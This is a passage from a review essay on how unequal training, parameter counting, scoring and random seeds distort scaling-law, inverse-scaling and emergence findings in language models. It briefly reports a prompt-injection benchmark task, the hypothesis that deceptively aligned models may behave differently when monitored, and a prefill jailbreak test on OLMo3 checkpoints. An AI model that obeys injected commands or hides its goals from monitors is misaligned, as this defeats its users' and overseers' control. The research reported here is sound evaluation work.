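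Their own experiments have limits too. Their largest model was much smaller than those in the Chinchilla study, and they tuned the settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio. They checked for this bias and judged its effect to be small. Their final law, when extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, also predicts a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

### How much does counting explain?

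Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, gave counting a larger role. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings, the parameters that represent each vocabulary token and its position, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the model sizes in the Chinchilla study:

total parameters = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3),

where N is the count without embeddings. For N of 1 million, embeddings make up 83% of the total. For N of 1 billion, they make up less than 5%. The old count therefore shrinks small models much more than large ones.

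Pearce and Song then used the Chinchilla loss law to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 size range, and analysed them with the old parameter count. The exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. The artificial models all followed the Chinchilla law exactly, so bad training could not have caused any of the difference from Chinchilla's exponent.

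Pearce and Song supported the calculation with a small experiment. They trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters, but 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Using six cosine schedules of different lengths for each model, instead of one, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although the first diagnosis implied it would fall. With a single learning rate for all sizes and no decay, the exponent was 0.58, compared with 0.49 with tuned rates.

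Both investigations found that counting was the largest cause and decay a minor one. Their results differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the published 0.73, which already included an adjustment for batch size, and did not examine warmup length. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the 2020 study's scale, with about a thousand times as much computation as Pearce and Song, so their results are the better guide to how much each fault contributed. Pearce and Song's calculation shows that a counting choice can produce most of the false trend even when every model is equally well trained.

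### Equal tokens without equal progress

The small models had plenty of text for their size but learned too little from it because the warmup and batch size suited larger models. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, but barely changed it at the largest. A safety researcher who checks only token counts, or only tokens per parameter, would miss this kind of unequal convergence, which makes small models look worse than they could be and so exaggerates the benefit of size.

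A smooth trend is weak evidence that a comparison across model sizes is sound. In Porian and colleagues' results, poor training settings raised the small models' losses, while leaving the last layer out of the count understated their computation. The two errors nearly cancelled, so correcting them barely changed the curve of best loss against computation, even though it changed the recommended model sizes.

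The history of the diagnosis also suggests how to test other suspected confounds. The researcher has to correct the factor and check whether the trend across model sizes changes. Showing that the factor changes the scores is not enough, because it may change them by similar amounts at every size.

### How common and how large such choices are

Few scaling studies report enough detail for outsiders to make that check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or computation. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and 17 released scores or checkpoints.

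Li and colleagues also trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters and refitted the scaling law under different choices. Using one learning rate for every size instead of tuning it could change the law dramatically. The predicted best number of tokens per parameter for large budgets also depended on which runs they kept. It was below 18 when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. Adding checkpoints from the middle of training sometimes made the fit more stable and brought it closer to the Chinchilla law, but not reliably.

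Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) quantified these effects in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, using data from 485 trained models. Changing only the random starting weights can alter a model's loss by up to 4%. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that doubling a model's parameters lowers its loss by about 5%, so researchers may learn little about the effect of a modest difference in size from a single run of each model. The noise is often much smaller, however. Porian and colleagues estimated it at about 0.002 for well-tuned models with a loss below 3. In the published experiments that Choshen and colleagues reviewed, deliberate changes to training usually changed loss by 4% to 50%.

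Choshen and colleagues found mid-training checkpoints more useful than the Kaplan case might suggest. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, and including these checkpoints greatly improved predictions of a larger model's final loss, as long as they discarded roughly the first 10% of training. They acknowledge that a partly trained model generally differs from one that finished training on less text. An error of a few percent may be acceptable in a forecast, and the extra data can be worth it. But when the goal is to estimate the effect of model size, even a small error biases the trend if it grows or shrinks with size.

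## Claims that larger models get worse

The faults in the first scaling laws made size look more helpful than it was. Safety researchers have also reported inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, and part of such a trend could also come from differences in how fully the models were trained.

The best-known early case concerns truthfulness. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

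Lin and colleagues had expected something like this, because training rewards a model for predicting human text, which contains many popular falsehoods. A better predictor should therefore repeat more of them. Developers can usually hope that a bigger model will fix a smaller one's mistakes, but not if the training objective favours those mistakes, so inverse scaling looked like a safety warning.

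Two features of the test favour small models. A reply such as "no comment" counts as truthful, and the larger models gave more informative answers. Lin and colleagues also tested some of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. But the trend also appeared in model families not used for the filtering, and in a multiple-choice version where a model can't decline to answer. Unequal token counts can't explain the GPT-3 result either, since every size was trained on the same number of tokens.

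### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Contestants could try their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then tested them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. In samples of each task, people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

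| Task | What the model has to do | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, errors included | Correcting the error |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Giving the familiar ending |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Using the normal meaning |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a line containing a command without obeying it | Obeying the command |
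| Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Rejecting it |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continuing the pattern |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignoring the "not" |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Rounding to that many decimal places |
| Into the Unknown | Choose new information that would help answer a question | Choosing information already given |
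| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judging it by its outcome |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after nine examples with the same answer and one with a different answer | Copying the most recent answer |

Some of these failures have safety implications. A model that obeys commands hidden in its input is open to attack, and one that misses a "not" may cause the side effect a user told it to avoid. McKenzie and colleagues also suggested that deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues its intended goal in training but a different one elsewhere, might show inverse scaling, because larger models might be better at telling when people are monitoring them. Nobody had observed this at the time. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many entries did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

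McKenzie and colleagues used "larger" to mean trained with more computation, whether from more parameters or more data. Their main plots therefore aren't designed to separate model size from amount of training, although the mix of models in a family often separates them anyway. The token counts below for Gopher, PaLM and the smaller Chinchilla models are calculated from the paper's estimates of training computation.

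| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic LM | 1.6M to 51.5B | 400B at every size | 250,000 to 8 |
| GPT-3 | 350M to 175B | 300B at every size | 860 to 1.7 |
| OPT (Meta) | 125M to 175B | 180B at every size | 1,440 to 1 |
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.5B | about 28B at every size | 230 to 19 |
| Gopher | 44M to 280B | about 300B at 7B and 280B | 43 to 1.1 for those two |
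| Chinchilla | 400M to 70B | roughly 200B to 500B, then 1.4T at 70B | about 1,000 to 20 |
| PaLM (Google) | 1B to 540B | 40B at 1B, about 780B at the other sizes | 40 at 1B, 96 at 8B, 1.4 at 540B |

Most of the winning tasks showed inverse scaling in the Anthropic and GPT-3 families. Within each family, every size was trained on the same number of tokens, so a difference in token counts can't have caused those trends. But the largest models may have done badly because they were the furthest from convergence, in which case their scores should rise with further training.

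### A negated question, worked through

One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, whose team submitted the task, split it into two skills, knowing the fact and noticing the "not". They modelled accuracy as

accuracy = q·s + (1 − q)(1 − s),

where q is accuracy on the original questions without "not", and s runs from 0 for a model that ignores negation to 1 for one that always takes it into account. If s is zero, accuracy is 1 − q, so the more a model knows, the worse it does. This fits GPT-3 fairly well.

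| GPT-3 model | Accuracy without "not" | Predicted accuracy if the model ignores "not" | Measured accuracy with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| 1.3B | 47% | 53% | 54% |
| 6.7B | 61% | 39% | 36% |
| 175B | 76% | 24% | 33% |

The trend is steeper than it would be on a random sample because Zhang and colleagues drew these 100 questions from a set whose original versions were clearly easier for larger models.

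To test whether training could change the trend, they then fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences from film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review does, or does not, suggest the film is good or bad. When 0.01% of the statements were negated, one pass through the data produced inverse scaling on negated statements. Three passes produced a U-shape, in which performance fell with model size and then rose again for the largest models. With 0.1% negated, the trend was U-shaped after one pass, but after three passes performance rose with model size.

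The model sizes and data stayed the same, so the amount of training alone reversed the trend. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training improves predictions for the common statements first and for the rare negated ones only later. After one pass through the data, a larger model may have nearly converged on judging reviews but still have most of its learning about negation to do. Because the models were small and the text artificial, the experiment shows that incomplete training can cause inverse scaling but doesn't establish that it did so in GPT-3.

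### The prize tasks through training

McKenzie and colleagues also tested each of the eight Anthropic sizes at 15 checkpoints. The first came after 34 million tokens, the token count doubled at each subsequent checkpoint up to 275 billion, and the last came at 400 billion.

| As training continued | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Worse at every size | Hindsight Neglect, NeQA, Pattern Match Suppression |
| Worse only in large models | Sig Figs, Into the Unknown |
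| Mostly better in small models, but better and then worse in large ones | Redefine, Memo Trap, Repetitive Algebra, Prompt Injection |
| Reversed more than once | Modus Tollens at every size, Resisting Correction in the largest model |

On Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy dropped sharply at around a billion tokens in every model except the smallest, where it dropped later. A researcher who compared the models between those two points would have found that the smallest scored highest, but this inverse scaling would have come only from unequal progress, because the smallest model had not yet learned to continue patterns.

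The reversals on Modus Tollens may mean very little. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a slight shift in a model's preference between "Yes" and "No" can move its accuracy from near 100% to near zero.

### Eight Pythia models on twelve tests

In *Emergent inabilities*, Michaelov and Bergen ran a similar study on the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. They tested the suite's eight sizes, each at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. They used every prize task except Prompt Injection, along with two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA: MC1, which has one true option per question, and MC2, which can have several.

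For each test, they fitted accuracy to the logarithms of size and tokens and to the interaction between these logarithms. A negative interaction means that larger models lose more accuracy as training continues. On five tests, all three effects were negative and statistically significant. The table gives t-values, which are the estimated effects divided by their uncertainty.

| Test | Size | Tokens | Interaction | Fitted size trend becomes negative after |
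|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 | less than 4B tokens |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 | less than 4B tokens |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 | about 5B tokens |
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 | about 9B tokens |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 | about 20B tokens |

The last column follows from the other figures. In the fitted model, the slope with size at a given token count is

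slope = a + b·d,

where a is the size effect, b is the interaction, and d is the logarithm of the token count in standard deviations from its average. The slope is zero when d = −a/b. Every size has a result at every checkpoint, so the three t-values are in the same proportion as the effects themselves and can stand in for a and b.

According to this fit, larger Pythia models do better on Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression after 4 billion training tokens but worse after 300 billion. A straight-line fit is crude, and the real early trend may be flat rather than positive. Either way, a researcher who looked only at the early checkpoints could miss the inverse scaling.

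On these five tests, performance declines with both model size and the number of training tokens. If a developer trains larger models on more text, as Google did with Gemma 3, a comparison of the finished models will show a steeper decline than size alone would cause.

The remaining results are less consistent. Accuracy fell late in training on Redefine in the two largest models, and on Repetitive Algebra and Resisting Correction in the 12B model only. NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown and Modus Tollens showed no clear pattern. Michaelov and Bergen point out that the performance of Anthropic's 13B and 52B models declined on the first three of these four tasks, so the largest Pythia model may be slightly smaller than the size where the problem begins. However, the two papers describe NeQA differently, since McKenzie and colleagues saw a decline at every Anthropic size. Each Pythia size was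 also trained only once, so some of these results could be due to chance.

### Other trends that depend on when researchers look

Research on human reading shows a similar pattern. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) tested how well surprisal, a model's loss on a single word, predicts the time people spend on each word, using the same eight Pythia models. After 2 billion training tokens, model size had no systematic relationship with accuracy. After 300 billion, every increase in size made the predictions worse.

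Oh and Schuler also plotted fit to reading times against how well the models predicted text, and found that models of all sizes lay on one continuous curve. Size would therefore make little or no difference in a matched-loss comparison. Larger models fit human reading times worse because they become better than people at predicting text. Small models don't have the capacity to predict text that well, so the effect of size is real and is mediated by loss.

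In the opposite case, more training removes a small model's advantage. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters after pre-training and post-training. When each was pre-trained on 80 billion tokens, the smaller model performed slightly better. At that point, the larger model had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on 80. The larger model was clearly better only after both had been trained on much more text.

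Long training doesn't guarantee stable results, either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the open models OLMo3 and Apertus, which were trained for 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount. In one test, the model sees examples whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and then a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. OLMo3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout training.

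Scores also fluctuated on some of their other tests, which closely resemble Repetitive Algebra and TruthfulQA. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the fluctuations but did not remove them. The larger models copied patterns less often overall, so this is not inverse scaling. But a comparison using one checkpoint per size could show almost any trend on such a test.

The swings can also affect safety. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo3 checkpoints the same post-training, then attacked the resulting models by writing the start of a harmful reply for them to continue. The model from the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint resisted 53% of the time, while the one from the 4.9-trillion-token checkpoint resisted 21% of the time.

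### Trends that turn upward again

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the eleven prize tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose again as model size increased, forming a U-shape. Accuracy on Repetitive Algebra rose with every increase in size. The other four tasks, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine, Into the Unknown and Prompt Injection, still showed inverse scaling. With one worked example in the prompt, those four became U-shaped or flat.

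Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if its "not" were missing, and that large models learn to tell the two apart. They did not test this explanation. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

In the downward part of the U, model size and amount of training vary together. The 1B model, which the researchers added for this study, was trained on 40 billion tokens, and the 8B model on nearly 20 times as many. The small model may have scored well because it was still early in training, before the decline that Michaelov and Bergen saw in several Pythia models.

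The upward part is better evidence for an effect of size, because it must lie among the 8B, 62B and 540B models, which were all trained on about the same number of tokens. But the study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether the 62B model would also have recovered with more text, or how the 540B model's results would have changed if it had been trained on more than 1.4 tokens per parameter. Comparing PaLM with Gopher or GPT-3 can't answer these questions either, because PaLM was trained on different text and more of it.

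### Longer answers as an explanation

A more recent claim concerns the length of models' answers rather than their pre-training. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. On 115 of these, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28 percentage points. Hakim argues that the large models write too much and that this leads them to make errors.

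To test this, Hakim asked seven models to answer the 115 problems briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. On the mathematics and science sets, the large models overtook the small ones. Only the prompt changed, so the large models already had the ability that the new prompt recovered.

The large models' improvement under the brief prompt doesn't establish that long answers caused their poor results. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, so some improvement under any new prompt is likely. The scoring also marked a response wrong if it contained no recognisable choice, and the brief prompt asked for a letter while the standard multiple-choice prompt didn't. This may have raised wordy models' scores without improving their reasoning. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and judged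 that the scoring had parsed 98.5% of them correctly, so this effect is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

The pooled models also differ greatly in training, and Hakim does not control for these differences. The models come from several companies and were released between 2023 and 2025. Some are base models without instruction training, and two are pruned versions of a larger Llama model. The small group has many recent instruction-tuned models, while the large models in the brevity experiment include DeepSeek 67B, a base model from 2023. That experiment also counts a 32B model as large, despite the 70B threshold. The paper reports groups of 10 small and 11 large models, but its list contains 19 and 4.

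Hakim also reports declines within families, which avoids some of these issues. Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B scored 62% to 83% on the selected problems, and the 32B model scored 40%. But the selection of problems affects this comparison too, and the amount or kind of post-training may differ with size. Hakim suspects that human raters' preference for thorough answers teaches larger models to be wordier. If so, differences in post-training affect the scores through answer length, and the two explanations are compatible.

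### The evidence task by task

If larger models do worse because they are further from convergence, more training should improve them and shrink the gap. Comparing the checkpoints gives a rough test of this for each task.

| Test | Effect of further training on larger models | Did unequal convergence produce the trend? |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Worse in Pythia | Unlikely |
| Memo Trap | Worse in Pythia; better, then worse in Anthropic's models | Unlikely |
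| Hindsight Neglect, Pattern Match Suppression | Worse in both families | Unlikely for the finished models |
| Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Worse in Anthropic's models, no clear pattern in Pythia | Little sign of it |
| Redefine, Repetitive Algebra | Worse late in training in both families | Little sign of it, though Repetitive Algebra varies by family |
| Prompt Injection | Better, then worse in Anthropic's models | Little sign of it; not tested on Pythia |
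| NeQA | Worse in Anthropic's models, no clear pattern in Pythia | Plausible, given the fine-tuning experiment |
| Resisting Correction | Several reversals in Anthropic's largest model, a late drop in Pythia 12B | Unclear |
| Modus Tollens | Several reversals in Anthropic's models, no clear pattern in Pythia | Can't tell from single checkpoints |

The case for real inverse scaling at equal tokens is strongest for the first three rows. On these tests, the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter and further training made them worse, so the decline would probably have been larger if training had continued. This holds only over the range researchers have tested. Performance on Hindsight Neglect recovered in the largest PaLM model, and GPT-4 solved the task.

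Chinchilla was trained on more text than Gopher but scored higher on TruthfulQA, so more training text doesn't always lower the score. McKenzie and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human preferences can reverse the trend for common misconceptions. The decline in Pythia's pre-trained models therefore may not carry over to the chatbots people use.

The NeQA trend could well depend on how long the models were trained. Zhang and colleagues reversed a similar trend by training for longer, but Anthropic's models kept getting worse up to 400 billion tokens. Both results could be correct if models learn negation late in training, because the largest Anthropic model was trained on 8 tokens per parameter. Testing this would require training a model of that size for much longer and checking whether its accuracy eventually rises.

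## Claims that abilities appear suddenly

If large models learn negation only late in training, a researcher who tests them too early will report that they lack it. Researchers could make the same mistake about abilities that seem to appear suddenly at a particular model size.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. (Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely, is a different phenomenon despite the name.)

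GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest models, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better.

These thresholds are imprecise because each family has only a few sizes. Gopher has no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so a gradual improvement anywhere in that range would look like a jump.

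### Why a size threshold may be a loss threshold

As Wei and colleagues noted, many model families trained every size on the same amount of text. Within such a family, loss falls as size rises, so a jump in ability at a given size is also a jump at a given loss. Comparing the finished models therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of loss.

Suppose that an ability appears whenever a model's loss falls below some value η. Rearranging the Chinchilla loss law gives the smallest model that gets there with D training tokens:

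N = (A / (η − E − B/D^β))^(1/α).

The table uses the corrected constants and a threshold of 2.2. Both the threshold and the resulting sizes are illustrative.

| Training tokens | Smallest model with the ability |
|---|---|
| 50B | 19B parameters |
| 100B | 6.6B |
| 300B | 2.8B |
| 3T | 1.3B |
| 15T | 1.0B |
| Unlimited | 0.8B |

A researcher who trained models of every size on 300 billion tokens would report that the ability emerges at about 3 billion parameters. But models between 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters would fail only because they were undertrained, and could gain the ability if trained on more text. Models below 0.8 billion parameters would lack it however much text they were trained on.

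A score stuck at chance is also easy to mistake for convergence. More training doesn't change the score until the loss crosses the threshold, so a researcher who compares two neighbouring checkpoints may conclude that the model has converged even though it hasn't begun to improve on the task.

### Comparing models at equal loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues examined whether model size still matters when loss is equal. They took checkpoints from six of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. They tested each checkpoint on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, with two worked examples in the prompt.

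The effect of model size on accuracy depended on what the researchers held equal. Larger models were more accurate with the same number of tokens, but smaller models, apart from the 125M model, were more accurate with the same amount of computation. At equal perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, the curves for all sizes largely overlapped.

Six of the tasks looked emergent in the finished models. Accuracy on them rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.08). But the rise was continuous across the checkpoints, so some of the apparent suddenness came from looking at only a few finished models.

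In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) varied both model size and the amount of training. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens. All three used the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 tasks.

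On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions, and a set of school maths problems in both English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores at the same loss, but on most tasks their scores differed with the same amount of computation.

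Du and colleagues trained 28 more models to avoid relying on checkpoints with unfinished learning-rate decay. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, each with a learning-rate schedule matched to the length of its run. Scores on the easier tasks again followed a common curve. On the four harder tasks, all 28 models stayed close to chance.

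The evidence for a threshold at 2.2 therefore comes mainly from three training runs. The four tasks also amount to two kinds of test, each in two languages, so their agreement is less striking than it sounds. Du and colleagues did find similar turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks, but they used the same three runs. Published results for LLaMA and Pythia support the link between loss and scores on easier tasks, but they could not be used to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or the maths problems and Meta did not release LLaMA's checkpoints.

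If the result holds, a small model gains an ability at the same loss as a large one, provided it can reach that loss, so the size at which the ability appears has no special significance. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. This definition still includes a threshold, so forecasting remains difficult.

Size still matters as a way to reach lower loss, but a matched-loss comparison leaves out that part of its effect.

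### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's chance of reasoning correctly can improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score appears to jump.

Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

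Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that scored near chance. But they judged the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer.

For multiple-choice questions, a lower loss on the correct answer can mislead. Xia and colleagues found that wrong answers also became more probable as models improved, and that the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only late in training. Du and colleagues argue that a fair measure must capture whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

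Du and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that ignores the question scores 1.5 if it always chooses A and 0.75 if it gives every option 25%. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore look like smooth progress even though the model has learned nothing about the subject. In Du and colleagues' runs, the Brier score on the two exams fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

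The scoring explanation probably accounts for many jumps but not all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest jumps remained emergent. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) names modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks that the scoring explanation does not fully account for.

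A researcher can separate the effect of scoring from that of unequal convergence by scoring the same checkpoints in a different way and by training all the models on more tokens. If the jump disappears under the new scoring, the original scoring produced it. If the jump remains but moves to a smaller model size with more training, it depends on training progress. Both can contribute, with the scoring making the jump steeper and the amount of training determining the model size at which it occurs.

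### Two outcomes from different random seeds

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size could therefore find either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

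Zhao and colleagues trained every model to convergence on numbers of the lengths it practised, so incomplete training on those lengths can't explain the clusters. Scoring can't fully explain them either, because the two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

There was also a real minimum size for success. Models with a single layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they were trained on. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

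The experiment with ordinary language models is less convincing about the effect of model size. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, using 80 seeds for each. They then trained the models on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The 0.5B models split into a group near 0% on MMLU and a group at 25% or above, while the 1.5B models all scored around 25% or more.

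However, the smaller models were trained for two passes through the data and the larger ones for five, so unequal training could explain some of the difference between the sizes. Guessing would give a score of 25%, so many models in the higher group may have learned little more than how to answer in the required format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to complete the second copy of a repeated string. All 160M and 410M models learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models. The jump was visible in the probability of the correct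 token, a continuous measure.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. To copy a string, a model needs a sparse attention pattern, which puts most of the weight on a few particular tokens. Each attention head in the model computes one pattern. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before the jump, which recovered most of the improvement.

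They then trained small networks on artificial tasks with known patterns. Longer inputs made the patterns harder to learn, and networks with more attention heads learned them faster. When they pushed the attention towards the correct pattern, the long period without progress almost disappeared. This supports their explanation for why larger models learn such abilities sooner, although the language models in the study were all small and the skills basic.

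If abilities appear after a random wait that is shorter in larger models, a difference between model sizes can reflect both chance and unequal convergence. Suppose the wait averages 300 billion training tokens in small models and 60 billion in large ones, and the ability is equally likely to appear at any moment until it does. After 300 billion tokens, 63% of the small models and 99% of the large ones would have it. After 1.5 trillion tokens, 99% of the small models would have it too, and the apparent effect of size would be gone.

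Training several seeds at each size for much longer would distinguish a delay from a lasting difference between runs. If the failed runs eventually succeed, they had not yet converged on that ability. If the runs remain in two clusters, as in the addition experiment, the seed has an effect that more training doesn't remove.

### Different exposure to test-like questions

Models can also differ in how much they have trained on a type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, which is training on the test's actual questions. Some developers now include instructions or question-and-answer material in pre-training, and others choose training text partly by how much it raises benchmark scores.

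Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the English school maths problems that Du and colleagues also used. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a percentage point.

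The practice also changed where abilities seemed to emerge. The next table shows the older models' MMLU results. The last column gives the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of computation.

| Practice questions | Computation at which scores rise above chance | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 operations | 63% |
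| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 95% |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. The smaller models had probably already learned some of the material but could not handle the multiple-choice format. In support of this, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of asking for a letter, scores improved more smoothly with scale and the newer models lost their advantage. The jump remained when they kept the format and switched to the Brier score.

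This explanation is close to unequal convergence, because a model that improves so much after a little practice had not converged on MMLU. But the model may have lacked a particular kind of data rather than training in general. To test this, a researcher could continue training one copy of a small model on general text and another on the practice questions. If only the second copy improves, the original model lacked exposure to the format. If both improve, it may have been undertrained more broadly.

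### Where loss stops predicting ability

Models with the same loss can have different abilities because loss is an average over many kinds of text. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that the loss on individual passages can suddenly drop or rise while the average falls smoothly. Zhao and colleagues found that, across 80 seeds, the models' training losses formed one smooth cluster but their losses on MMLU questions formed more than one. Du and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not have detected such differences between seeds.

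Changing the training text further weakens the connection between loss and ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports earlier evidence that loss corresponds to ability across changes in size, architecture and training settings, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. Du and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable when they are measured on different text or on text split into tokens differently, so their threshold of 2.2 can't serve as a warning level for another developer's models.

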